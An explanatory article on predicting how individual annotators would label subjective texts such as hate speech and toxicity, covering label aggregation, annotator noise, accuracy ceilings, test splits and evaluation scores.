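# Predicting individual annotators' labels with language models on subjective tasks

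## What it means to predict one annotator's label

Individual label prediction means predicting which label a particular annotator, a person who labels text, would give to a particular piece of text. The research deals mostly with subjective tasks, where competent annotators disagree. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) lists sentiment, hate speech, toxicity, sarcasm and emotion among these tasks. In GoEmotions, a dataset of Reddit posts with emotion labels, agreement between annotators is 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

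Dataset builders usually ask several annotators to label each item and keep the most common answer, called the majority label. Some also keep each annotator's label. Researchers need these disaggregated labels to study individual annotators.

One tweet in a dataset of about 10,000 English tweets reads, "This is why so many people think Germans are the worst tourist." Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, judged whether it was offensive. Two said no and three said yes, which *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023) records as 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, with a majority label of 1. A program that learns from majority labels gets the same 1 for this tweet as for a tweet that all five workers found offensive. Close votes are common in this dataset, partly because its builders picked tweets that were likely to divide people. Almost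 30% of the items ended three to two.

Losing two votes matters more when the same people are repeatedly outvoted than when it happens on a single tweet. Leonardelli and colleagues also describe 1,120 tweets about immigration and Brexit, each labelled for hate speech by three Muslim immigrants to the UK and a control group of three others. Whenever the two groups split completely, the immigrants labelled the tweet as hateful and the control group did not. A three-to-three split has no majority, so the organisers chose the majority label for tied tweets at random.

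Majority voting can also make a dataset inconsistent. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) gives a hypothetical example of two sentences that contain the same phrase. Most of the people who label the first sentence find the phrase offensive, and most of the people who label the second do not. The majority labels then contradict each other, although every annotator may have applied a consistent standard. A model trained on the majority labels therefore learns from noisy data, even though the individual labels followed a pattern.

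### The three targets

Annotator j gives item i the label y_ij. These labels form a matrix with a row for each item and a column for each annotator. Most cells are usually empty because each annotator labels only some of the items. In the Gab Hate Corpus, a collection of social media posts that Davani and colleagues use, 18 annotators produced 86,529 labels for 27,665 posts, which fills about 17% of the matrix.

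A model can aim at three different things for an item. Write A_i for the set of annotators who labelled item i. The soft label is the share of them who chose each possible label k:

p_i(k) = (number of annotators in A_i with y_ij = k) / (number of annotators in A_i)

The majority label is the k with the largest share.

| Target | Output for item i | Value for the tweet about German tourists |
|---|---|---|
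| Individual label | y_ij, one label for each annotator j | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Soft label | p_i(k), one share for each label k | 0.4 for "not offensive", 0.6 for "offensive" |
| Majority label | the label with the largest share | 1 |

The individual labels determine the soft label, and the soft label determines the majority label, but neither can be used to recover the individual labels in general. For example, five annotators choosing between two answers can label an item in 32 ways, 16 of which give a majority label of 1. A soft label of 0.6 narrows these to 10, because there are 10 ways to choose which three annotators answered 1, but it doesn't show which of the 10 is correct.

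A dataset of Arabic tweets on sexism shows the same thing with real people. A conservative man, a moderate woman and a liberal woman labelled every tweet. Their labels, in that order, are 0, 0, 1 for a tweet whose writer unfollows someone over a clip of unveiled women, and 1, 0, 0 for a tweet insisting on the differences between men and women. Both tweets have the majority label 0 and the same soft label, two thirds to one third, but the liberal woman dissented on the first and the conservative man on the second.

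*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, adds another prediction target, the label of a group such as women or older annotators. This label can also be derived from individual labels, as long as the dataset records who belongs to the group.

Soft labels can be made by counting real labels, but a builder working from a model's predictions should average the predicted probabilities instead. Suppose nothing in the training data separates the five workers, so the model gives each of them a 60% chance of answering "offensive". The best single guess for each worker is "offensive", and counting those guesses would make the panel look unanimous. Averaging the five probabilities gives 0.6, which is correct.

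The predicted majority label also depends on which annotators are included. The models of Davani and colleagues predict a label for every annotator in the dataset and then take the majority, because the list of people who originally labelled the item isn't available at that stage. For the Gab posts, the majority is taken over 18 annotators, most of whom never saw the post, so it may differ from the majority among the three or so who did.

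### From a hidden truth to differing perspectives

Researchers modelled annotators individually long before they treated disagreement as legitimate. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) dealt with patient records in which several doctors take a history from the same patient and write down different answers, and nobody knows the true one. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, believe Dawid and Skene's model was the first statistical model of annotation. They also note that a majority vote assumes all annotators are equally expert, which Dawid and Skene's model does not.

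In the model, each item has one true category, z_i, which nobody observes. Each annotator has a table of response probabilities, θ_j(k, l): how often annotator j answers l when the truth is k. Each category also has a prevalence, π_k, the share of items that truly belong to it. By Bayes's rule, the probability that item i belongs to category k is then proportional to

π_k × the product of θ_j(k, y_ij) over all annotators j who labelled the item.

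The true categories and the annotators' tables are both unknown at the start, so the method alternates between estimating them. It starts with provisional true categories, uses them to estimate each annotator's table, and then uses the tables to recompute the probability of each category for each item. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

In a worked example, Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, show how far the result can be from a vote. There are two categories, with prevalences of 0.2 and 0.8, and three annotators answer 1, 1 and 2. When the truth is 1, the annotators give these answers with probabilities 0.75, 0.65 and 0.1. When the truth is 2, the probabilities are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.8. The two products are

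- category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975
- category 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.0768

When the two probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, category 1 has a probability of only 0.11, although two of the three annotators chose it. Category 1 is rare, and those two annotators often choose it by mistake. The third annotator seldom chooses category 2 when it is wrong.

The model therefore describes individuals only by their errors. According to Xu and Jurgens's survey, disagreement in models of this kind reflects unreliable annotators, not ambiguous items. The table is also too coarse to represent an annotator who predictably objects to insults about nationality but not to swearing, because it holds a single rate for everything that is "truly" offensive. The assumption of a hidden truth is reasonable for a medical history, since the patient either had the symptom or did not. It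 is much harder to say what the hidden truth would be for the tweet about German tourists.

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, challenged the assumption using medical text, where one might expect it to hold. They asked annotators which relation a sentence expresses between two terms. One sentence reports that patients with severe renal failure who received gadolinium agents showed signs of a skin disease. Some annotators chose "cause" and others "side effect", and both readings are sensible. Annotators also disagreed about a sentence on the use of DDT against typhus when antibiotics were scarce, because only a deep reading implies that antibiotics treat typhus. They did not disagree about a plainer sentence on antibiotics and typhus. Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement is informative because it can show that a sentence is vague, that the available labels are poor, or that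 a worker is careless. They still marked workers as low quality for constantly disagreeing with the crowd and agreeing with nobody else. They mainly studied the spread of answers to each sentence, which is close to what later work calls the soft label.

Perspectivism is the view that differing labels on subjective tasks can each be legitimate, and that researchers should keep and model them. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) sets out this position, and Cabitza, Campagner and Basile published a version of the paper at a major AI conference in 2023. The 2021 text distinguishes weak from strong perspectivism. Weak perspectivists collect many opinions about each item but still reduce them to one label, for example through a weighted vote, while strong perspectivists keep all the labels through training and testing.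 Predicting individual labels requires the strong version, because a dataset with one combined label per item has no individual labels to predict.

Basile and colleagues argue that keeping every annotator's label gives a voice to people who hold minority views and stops a system from presenting the majority's opinion as objective advice. They acknowledge that builders must pay more annotators, that standard learning methods expect one label per item, and that testing is harder without a single right answer. They also concede that some labels differ because of error, inattention or negligence, and they leave separating these from real differences of view to later research. This is probably the most serious difficulty for perspectivism, because a lone dissenting label looks the same whether the annotator meant it or misread the text.

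Since 2021, the field has had common tests in the form of shared tasks, competitions in which teams build systems for the same data. The first, *SemEval-2021 Task 12* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021), mixed language with image classification and had only one clearly subjective task, judging which of two short texts is funnier. The 2023 edition used only subjective tasks, such as detecting misogyny and hate speech, and ranked teams mainly on soft labels. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which made predicting individual labels a separate task.

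### Language models and the datasets they label

A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text. Given some text, it computes which words are likely to come next, and it can write an answer by repeating this step. Earlier models such as BERT, which Davani and colleagues use, instead turn a text into a list of numbers (768 in the basic version of BERT), and a small added component converts the list into a label.

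Two common ways to make a language model predict labels are fine-tuning and prompting. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples for one task, which changes its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. For individual label prediction, each example would combine a text, an annotator and that annotator's label. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged. The prompt, which is the text a user gives the model as input, might contain a tweet, a question about it and some information about the annotator, such as their age or a few of their earlier labels.

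An LLM judge is a large language model that rates or compares outputs in place of a person. Developers of AI systems use them to help build preference datasets and safety datasets. A preference dataset contains questions with two or more possible answers and a record of which answer somebody preferred. Developers use it to train models to give answers that people like. Here y_ij is annotator j's choice among the answers to question i. A safety dataset contains texts or conversations with labels for whether they are harmful, and developers use it to train filters and test chatbots. DICES, for example, keeps many people's separate safety judgments of each chatbot conversation.

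The most obvious reason to predict individual labels for such datasets is the cost of collecting them from people. Having every annotator label every item in the Gab Hate Corpus would take another 411,441 human labels. Even a modest panel is expensive. Basile and colleagues recommend at least 12 annotators per item to get a statistically significant majority on a yes-or-no question, while many datasets have three to five.

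Some relevant annotators are hard to find, even with money to pay them. Davani and colleagues point out that annotators whose own experience bears on the task, such as members of a community that the tweets discuss, are rare on crowd work platforms and are outvoted when they do take part. If a few of them have labelled some items, a model could try to predict their labels for the rest. A builder could then report those predicted labels separately or give them more weight in the panel. Without any real labels from these people, the model has only a description of the missing annotator and whatever it learned to associate with that description in general training.

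Predicting disagreement is useful even when the final decision must be a single label. A content moderation system could act automatically when the annotators' predicted labels agree, and pass the post to a human moderator when they differ.

LLM judges are cheap and work at scale, so developers already use them, usually to get one label per item. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, warns that this may replace varied human judgments with one uniform view, which later models learn from. It argues that having people check the machine's labels is a weak safeguard, because workers tend to confirm a plausible suggestion. Predicting each annotator's label separately could avoid that uniformity, but only if the predictions differ where the annotators do, rather than repeating the majority label for everyone.

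## How much of an annotator's labelling can be predicted

A lone dissenting label may reflect a real objection or a misreading. A model can learn to predict the objection, since it will probably show up in the annotator's other labels, but not the misreading. Before choosing a model, a dataset builder therefore needs to know how much of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people and how much is noise, because the noise limits how accurate any model can be.

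### Four parts of the variation

Psychologists who study impressions of faces, voices and pictures separate stable differences from noise by splitting the variation in people's ratings into parts. The same method works for text. If annotator j rates item i on occasion t, the rating is

y_ijt = μ + a_i + b_j + c_ij + e_ijt

Here μ is the average of all ratings, and a_i is how far above or below μ people in general rate item i. The annotator's strictness, b_j, is their tendency to rate everything high or low. The interaction, c_ij, is the part of this annotator's reaction to this item that a_i and b_j don't explain. The residual, e_ijt, changes from one occasion to the next. If the last four terms are independent, their variances add up to the total variance of the ratings, so each accounts for a percentage of that total.

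*Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations* gives the example of two people who rate the same three images 1, 2, 3 and 5, 6, 7. Their ratings differ by four points on every image, so the two people differ only in strictness. If the second person had answered 7, 6, 5, their average would be the same but their order of preference would be reversed, which is an interaction between rater and image.

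| Part | Example in a toxicity dataset | What a model needs to learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Item | A threat that nearly everyone calls toxic | The text |
| Strictness | A person who calls half of all comments toxic | Some of the person's labels |
| Interaction | A person who objects to insults about nationality but not to swearing | The text, plus many of the person's labels or an informative description of them |
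| Residual | A slip or a guess | Nothing helps |

A model trained on majority labels learns only the item part. A model trained on individual labels can also learn each annotator's strictness, which is fairly easy, and the interaction, which is harder. It can learn even a stable interaction only if the interaction follows a pattern that shows up in the annotator's other labels. For example, an annotator might object to a tweet every time she sees it because it mentions her home town, but none of her other labels would reveal that.

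Strictness is also hard to interpret. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* points out that a person who gives high ratings may find the voices more attractive, or may just use the top of the scale more. The difference matters if a builder wants to treat the labels as opinions, but not for predicting the person's next label.

A common approach for yes-or-no labels is to model the log-odds of a "yes" (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no") as a sum of terms. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses a model of this kind, the Rasch model from educational testing, to compare language models with human raters on a set of questions about hateful comments. When asked whether a comment was hate speech, all the language models were less severe than their answers to the other questions would predict. Adjusting a language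 model's overall severity would therefore not correct its answers to that question.

Most text datasets have one label per annotator and item, so no calculation can separate the annotator-item interaction from the residual without further assumptions. To avoid those assumptions, the dataset's builder has to ask some annotators to label the same items twice.

### Where the disagreement comes from

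In their survey, Xu and Jurgens sort the causes of disagreement into data, task and annotator factors. Data factors include missing context and ambiguous wording. Task factors include vague guidelines, the rating scale, the order of the items and fatigue. Annotator factors include personal values, group identity and carelessness. They mark each cause as systematic or random, because a model can learn only systematic variation.

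One cause can contribute to several parts of the variance. If one annotator always takes a sarcastic post literally and another always sees the joke, the post's ambiguity produces an interaction. If a third annotator wavers between the two readings, the ambiguity also produces residual noise. A vague guideline can have stable effects too, if each annotator consistently applies their own interpretation of it. A model could learn those interpretations, although they may show little about the annotators' values. Xu and Jurgens acknowledge that the three groups of causes sometimes can't be separated cleanly, and they find that few existing models represent data or task causes.

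### How often annotators contradict themselves

*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) measured the noise in annotators' labels by asking people to label the same items twice, two weeks apart. The four tasks were judging offensiveness, judging sentiment, deciding whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), and deciding whether an expression refers to something (anaphora). Each task used 50 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The participants were native English speakers in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. Of the 30 who began, 16 finished both rounds of every task.

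| Task | Same person agrees after two weeks | Two different people agree |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Entailment | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Anaphora | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All four | 74.2% | 66.7% |

The annotators contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time. Self-agreement ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5% across individuals, so the inconsistency wasn't limited to a few careless people.

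The two columns also give a rough estimate of how much disagreement is stable. Suppose annotators j and k call an item offensive with probabilities q_j and q_k, independently on each occasion. Their chances of contradicting their own earlier answers are 2q_j(1 − q_j) and 2q_k(1 − q_k), and their chance of disagreeing with each other is q_j(1 − q_k) + q_k(1 − q_j). Subtracting the average of the two self-contradiction rates from the chance that they disagree with each other leaves (q_j − q_k)², which is zero when their probabilities are the same. For offensiveness, different people disagreed 31.7% of the time, and the same person gave a different answer 25.6% of the time. The difference of 6.1 points is about a fifth of the disagreement between people. The other four fifths is the amount that individual inconsistency alone would produce.

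By the same calculation, stable differences between annotators make up about a third of the disagreement on entailment, which many researchers regard as the more objective task. Sixteen people and 50 hand-picked items per task are too few to rank the tasks with confidence, but the result is a reason not to assume that such differences must explain much of the disagreement on a task about offence.

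Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, found almost the same self-agreement, 74.5%, on hate speech. They had 22 speakers of German and English label 96 texts twice, at least two weeks apart, with half the texts in the other language the second time. Pairs of different people agreed 64.2% of the time, so the stable share is a little under 30%. Individual self-agreement varied much more in this study, from 20.0% to 91.6%. Coin flips would give 50%, so the person at 20% may have mixed up the answer options. The majority label stayed the same for 88.4% of items, more than the typical individual's, because individual slips partly cancel out in a vote. A majority label is therefore easier to predict than a single person's label, even for a perfect model.

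Inconsistency also depends on who labels and how. The same paper cites an abusive-language project in which closely supervised experts reached a chance-corrected self-agreement of 0.89. The bilingual annotators reached 0.49.

### The ceiling on accuracy

When there are two possible labels and an annotator's self-agreement is 75%, the maximum accuracy is between 75% and about 85%, depending on how the annotator's uncertainty is spread over the items.

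Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, define an annotator's primary label for an item as the one they would give most often if they labelled it repeatedly without remembering earlier answers. Let f be the probability that the annotator gives the other label on a particular occasion, so f is at most ½. The best any model can do is predict the primary label, which is correct with probability 1 − f. Two answers agree if both are the primary label or both are the other one, so the self-agreement for that item is

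s = (1 − f)² + f² = 1 − 2f(1 − f)

Suppose first that f is the same everywhere. Setting s to 0.75 gives 2f(1 − f) = 0.25, and solving this quadratic gives

f = (1 − √(1 − 2 × 0.25)) / 2 ≈ 0.146

The best possible accuracy is then 1 − 0.146, or about 85%.

Now suppose the annotator is certain about half the items and flips a coin for the rest. Self-agreement is 100% on the first half and 50% on the second, which again averages 75%. A perfect model gets all of the first half right and half of the second, so its accuracy is only 75%.

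Any other spread of uncertainty gives a result within this range. Let S be the average self-agreement and m the average of f. The best accuracy is then 1 − m.

- Because f is at most ½, 2(1 − f) is at least 1, and so 2f(1 − f) is at least f. Averaging over items gives 1 − S ≥ m, so the best accuracy is at least S.
- The curve f(1 − f) bends downwards, so its average can't exceed m(1 − m). This gives 1 − S ≤ 2m(1 − m), so the best accuracy is at most (1 + √(2S − 1)) / 2.

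| Self-agreement | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 75% | 75% | 85% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

Real data probably fall within the range. In the bilingual hate speech study, people tended to contradict themselves on the same items they disagreed about with each other (a correlation of 0.62). The uncertainty is therefore uneven across items, and the ceiling should be below 85%.

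The calculation doesn't cover sentiment or entailment, which had three possible labels. The 75% comes partly from items chosen for being contentious, so a dataset with many easy items will have a higher ceiling. The calculation also assumes that the second answer is independent of the first. People who remember their first answer may repeat it, which would make them look more consistent than they are. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* found that memory had only a small effect on repeated ratings of pictures, but the same may not be true of a short list of striking comments repeated within an hour. The calculation also treats a sincere change of mind as noise.

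Gordon and colleagues use f to remove the noise from soft labels. With two labels, if a share p of annotators chose a label, the estimated share whose primary label it is comes to

p* = (p − f) / (1 − 2f)

with negative results set to zero. In the Jigsaw dataset, a large collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, they estimate an average f of 0.122 from repeated questions. At that rate, a 40% minority shrinks to 37%, while a 10% minority disappears. In practice they estimate f separately for items with different levels of disagreement.

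Much disagreement remains after this correction. A hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority label would score 1 against the majority labels, but it scored 0.73 against the annotators' estimated primary labels. The score measures how well the classifier ranks toxic comments above harmless ones (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). A model that predicts individual annotators' labels could recover some of that shortfall.

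### Evidence that some differences are systematic

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people's attitudes correlate with their toxicity ratings. The researchers asked 641 American crowd workers to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts contained swearing, five were in African American English, and five expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing, including one that rejected Black doctors as a matter of "preference". The workers then answered questions about their politics and beliefs.

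Workers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive (correlation −0.51), while workers who thought hate speech harmful rated them as more offensive (0.45). Conservative workers rated these posts as less offensive than liberal workers did, but across the paper's two studies, more conservative workers tended to rate African American English as more toxic. Strictness alone can't explain this reversal, which is a systematic interaction between annotator and text.

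These correlations overstate how well attitudes predict a single label, because each uses a worker's average over five posts, which cancels some of the noise. Even then, a correlation of −0.51 accounts for only about a quarter of the variance between workers. The second study more closely resembled ordinary dataset annotation, with 173 annotators, 571 posts and six ratings per post. Annotators with more racist beliefs still tended to give anti-Black posts lower ratings, but belief in the harm of hate speech was clearly associated only with ratings of racism. That study measured each attitude with a single question, which may have weakened the results.

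Later work has found weaker effects. *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024) tested gender and three attitude scales against yes-or-no labels. The effect of gender disappeared after correction for multiple comparisons. Only one scale had a significant effect, and only for people who scored "high" on it, not for those who scored "very high".

*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analysed four datasets of harmful language with models that give every item and every annotator their own baseline. In two of them, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect by itself, although some did in combination with features of the text. In one dataset, for example, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'. Maurer and colleagues also split the annotators of a third dataset, D3CODE, into two similar halves and analysed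 each, to test whether such patterns carry over to new people. Only about half of the clear effects appeared in both halves.

In the fourth dataset, only two characteristics had a clear effect in all three samples analysed: whether the annotator was fine with seeing the comment and whether they wanted it removed. Both are almost restatements of the toxicity label, so a model wouldn't have them for a comment the person hasn't judged. Broader traits explain little. In PluriHarms, Li, Mire and colleagues' (2026) dataset of harm ratings, they account for about 2% of the variance. An annotator can therefore have stable reactions that are hard to infer from a questionnaire.

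### Labels without a stable preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some of the preferences developers use to train language models aren't stable attitudes. They draw on survey research from the 1960s onwards, which found that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. They call such answers non-attitudes. Other answers are constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant, so a change of wording can change the answer. Others result from faults in the task, such as a confusing question, and only the rest are genuine preferences.

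Ghafouri and colleagues draw part of their evidence from PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers. One annotator scored the same polite reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They found 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They selected only inconsistent cases, so these counts don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

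PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so it compares the same annotator's ratings of prompts with nearly the same meaning. On a scale from 0 to 100, 16.7% of these pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Only three pairs of prompts were similar enough to use, and small differences in wording might matter to some people.

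The inconsistency also affects the majority label. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. The filtered labels aren't necessarily better, because someone who gives nearly everything a score close to 100 will look very consistent. The filter may therefore partly select for strictness and remove people with a more permissive view. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve models trained on the data.

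Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain annotators' inconsistencies, which persist among people who pass attention checks. They partly accept the objection that a wavering annotator may still have a weak preference. If someone chooses answer A over answer B in 75% of contexts, a model should predict A with a probability of 0.75, because predicting A with certainty would hide the uncertainty. If the annotator has no real attitude on the question (a non-attitude), there is nothing about their values to predict.

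Annotators can each label consistently and still disagree because they read the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting. If each is consistent, a model could predict both people's labels well, and the builder might still mistake their different readings for a difference in values.

### What the dataset must contain

A dataset needs an annotator ID for every label, and each ID must belong to one person. Maurer and colleagues discarded IDs with contradictory personal details because several people might have shared the same ID.

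Predicting an annotator's labels also requires enough labels from that person. Maurer and colleagues kept only annotators with at least ten items, and only items with at least three such annotators. After this filtering, annotators averaged about 13 labels each in one dataset and about 50 in another. Ten labels give a very rough idea of how strict someone is. If a person answers "toxic" half the time, the standard error of that rate is about 16 percentage points. Learning how the person reacts to a particular topic takes more labels, since only one or two of the ten items may mention it.

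Annotators must label overlapping sets of items, or a strict annotator will look the same as one who happened to receive worse texts. In one dataset, Maurer and colleagues found that Hindu annotators seemed to react differently to slang and misspellings. This was probably because the items with the most unusual spellings had, by coincidence, gone to more Hindu annotators, who tended to rate them as not hateful. PluriHarms avoids this problem because all 100 annotators rated all 150 prompts. Having every annotator rate every item is too expensive for a large dataset, but a shared subset of items would help.

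Repeated items are the rarest of the data needed to estimate how predictable an annotator's labels are. When Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing, they found only 56 that reported self-agreement, and most of those that gave the interval between labellings had repeated the items within the same session. A gap of about two weeks makes it harder for annotators to answer from memory. A builder can estimate a ceiling for the dataset much more easily than for each annotator. If true self-agreement is 75%, 400 repeated labels pooled across annotators would give an estimate accurate to within about 4 points, ignoring differences between people, while 20 repeats from one person would leave a margin of about 19 points.

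For datasets with no repeats, Gordon and colleagues estimate the noise with a technique from recommender systems, which predicts a person's label from the labels of people with similar patterns. On the Jigsaw data this gave an average f of 0.163, compared with 0.122 from actual repeats. The method tends to count a person's dissent as error when their views are stable but shared by nobody else.

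## Choosing test splits, baselines and scores

Researchers test a model that predicts individual labels by hiding some of the labels during training and then comparing the model's predictions with those labels. The result can depend on which labels they hide, how they count mistakes and which simple rules they compare the model with.

### Which labels to hide

In an instance split, researchers hide whole rows of the label matrix, so the test items are new but the model has seen other labels by the same annotators. In an annotator split, they hide whole columns, so the model has seen no labels by the annotators in the test set.

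In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on five datasets and tested it on both instance and annotator splits. Adding each annotator's ID to the input clearly improved predictions on the instance split but made almost no difference on the annotator split, where the IDs were new to the model. A good result on an instance split is therefore no evidence that a model can predict the labels of annotators it hasn't seen. The 2025 LeWiDi shared task didn't test this ability either, as Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge, because every annotator in its test sets also appeared in training.

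| Hidden part of the matrix | Practical question |
|---|---|
| Whole rows (instance split) | Can the model label new texts on behalf of annotators already in the dataset? |
| Whole columns (annotator split) | Can the model predict the labels of people who have labelled nothing? |
| Scattered cells | Can the model fill the gaps in a partly labelled dataset? |
| Rows and columns together | Can the model predict how new people would label new texts? |

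In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) hold out 5% of individual labels at random for testing, while keeping at least one label for every text and every annotator in the training set. This is probably the easiest of the four tests, because the model has trained on other labels from the same annotator and on other annotators' labels for the same text.

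An annotator split can also be easier than it looks if test texts appear in training with other people's labels, as they may in Orlikowski and colleagues' version. A model could then memorise the usual label for each text and score well without learning anything about people. Anyone building a simulated panel for new conversations, with no labels from the people it represents, should test on annotators and texts that are both absent from training.

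### Scores

Let T_j be the set of test items that annotator j labelled, n_j the number of these items, and ŷ_ij the model's prediction. Then

accuracy_j = (number of items in T_j with ŷ_ij = y_ij) / n_j

error rate_j = 1 − accuracy_j

Researchers can compute these scores over all labels at once or average them over annotators, and the results can differ widely. Suppose a model gets 90% of 900 labels right for one prolific annotator, and 60% of ten labels right for each of nine others. Its accuracy over all 990 labels is 87%, but the average of the ten annotators' accuracies is 63%. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) averages over annotators because a pooled score can hide poor predictions for people who contributed few labels. *Architectural Sweet Spots for Modeling Human Label Variation* (2023) does the same, and notes that separate scores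 also show how much performance varies between people. However, this method gives a score based on three test labels, which is mostly noise, as much weight as one based on 300.

Researchers can calculate these averages only if they have a model's predictions for each annotator. *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025) leaves out the annotator-level score for one older model because its developers had not released those predictions.

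For ratings on an ordered scale, a prediction of 5 is a smaller mistake than a prediction of 1 when the true label is 6. The normalised absolute distance takes this into account by dividing each miss by s, the difference between the highest and lowest possible ratings:

distance_j = (1 / n_j) × the sum of |y_ij − ŷ_ij| / s over the items in T_j

On a scale from 1 to 6, s is 5, so predicting 4 when the person answered 6 gives a distance of 2/5, or 40%. Leonardelli and colleagues use this distance for sarcasm and paraphrase ratings, although they average first over each item's annotators and then over items.

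Lowmanstone and colleagues square each normalised error, which gives large errors more weight. Squaring can favour predictions that fall between a person's likely answers. If a person is equally likely to answer 1 or 6, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 3.5, a rating that person would never give.

Macro-F1 is useful when one label is rare. For label k, let TP be the number of times the model correctly predicts k, FP the number of times it predicts k wrongly, and FN the number of times it misses a true k. Then

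F1_k = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1_k over all labels. Suppose an annotator calls 90 of 100 comments harmless. Always predicting "harmless" gives an accuracy of 90%, but the F1 is 0.95 for "harmless" and 0 for "toxic", so macro-F1 is only 0.47.

None of these scores shows whether a model can tell when someone will disagree with the others. For that, researchers can look at deviation items, the annotator-item pairs in which the annotator's label differs from the majority label m_i:

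deviation accuracy = (number of pairs with y_ij ≠ m_i and ŷ_ij = y_ij) / (number of pairs with y_ij ≠ m_i)

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies this score to people's preferences between chatbot answers. Its language model gets a little over a third of the deviation items right, while any rule that predicts the majority label gets none right.

Deviation accuracy is misleading by itself. With two labels, a model that always predicts the opposite of the majority label would score 100% on deviation items and get everything else wrong. He et al. therefore also calculate what they call alignment lift, which is how often the model departs from the majority when the annotator does, minus how often it departs when the annotator doesn't. A model that departs at random has a lift of about zero.

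Noise is also a bigger problem on deviation items than on other items, because a slip by an annotator who normally agrees with the others usually creates a deviation item. The highest achievable accuracy on deviation items is therefore often well below the ceiling for all labels. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, study a related problem in judging whether a tweet contains an argument with an unstated part. They use a score that accounts for each annotator's habits to test whether a model's errors fall on votes that are unusual for the person who cast them.

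### Whom the average hides

Lowmanstone and colleagues tested whether models do worse for some annotators than for others, using 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. For each annotator, they calculated how often other people labelled the same texts differently, and compared this with the model's normalised squared error for that annotator. Within a dataset, the error was 0.025 higher for each standard deviation of extra disagreement. When labels and predictions are both yes-or-no, that means 2.5 more mistakes per 100 labels.

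The researchers also expected worse predictions for people with fewer training labels, but found no significant effect. The study compared different people and did not remove labels from the same person, so it doesn't show that a builder can safely collect fewer labels from each person.

Lowmanstone and colleagues read the result as a bias towards people with popular opinions. It could equally reflect noise, since careless annotators also disagree with everyone else. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) gives some support to the noise explanation. Workers in that study judged how two pieces of text relate, and their individual labels were especially hard to predict when they were inconsistent on difficult cases.

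### Baselines

A model's score means little without the scores of simpler predictors on the same test labels. Four are especially useful:

- **Text only.** Researchers train the same model on the same labels but give it no information about the annotators. The difference in scores shows what that information adds.
- **Overall most frequent label.** This rule predicts the most common label in the training data for every item and every person. It can be hard to beat on accuracy when one label is rare.
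- **Own-majority.** This rule always predicts the label that the annotator in question uses most often. A model that does no better may have learned only how strict each person is. The rule needs some labels from each person, so it isn't available for complete strangers.
- **The item's true majority label.** This rule predicts the real majority for everyone. He and colleagues call it an oracle because it uses hidden labels that no model would have for a new text.

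The oracle is the most accurate predictor that gives every annotator the same label for an item. Its accuracy is one minus the share of deviation items. In He and colleagues' harmlessness data, annotators departed from the majority about 20% of the time, so the oracle gets about 80% of the labels right. If a model beats the oracle, knowing about individual annotators helps more than knowing the majority label for every item. Models that score lower may still be useful, because a builder doesn't know the true majority label for a new text.

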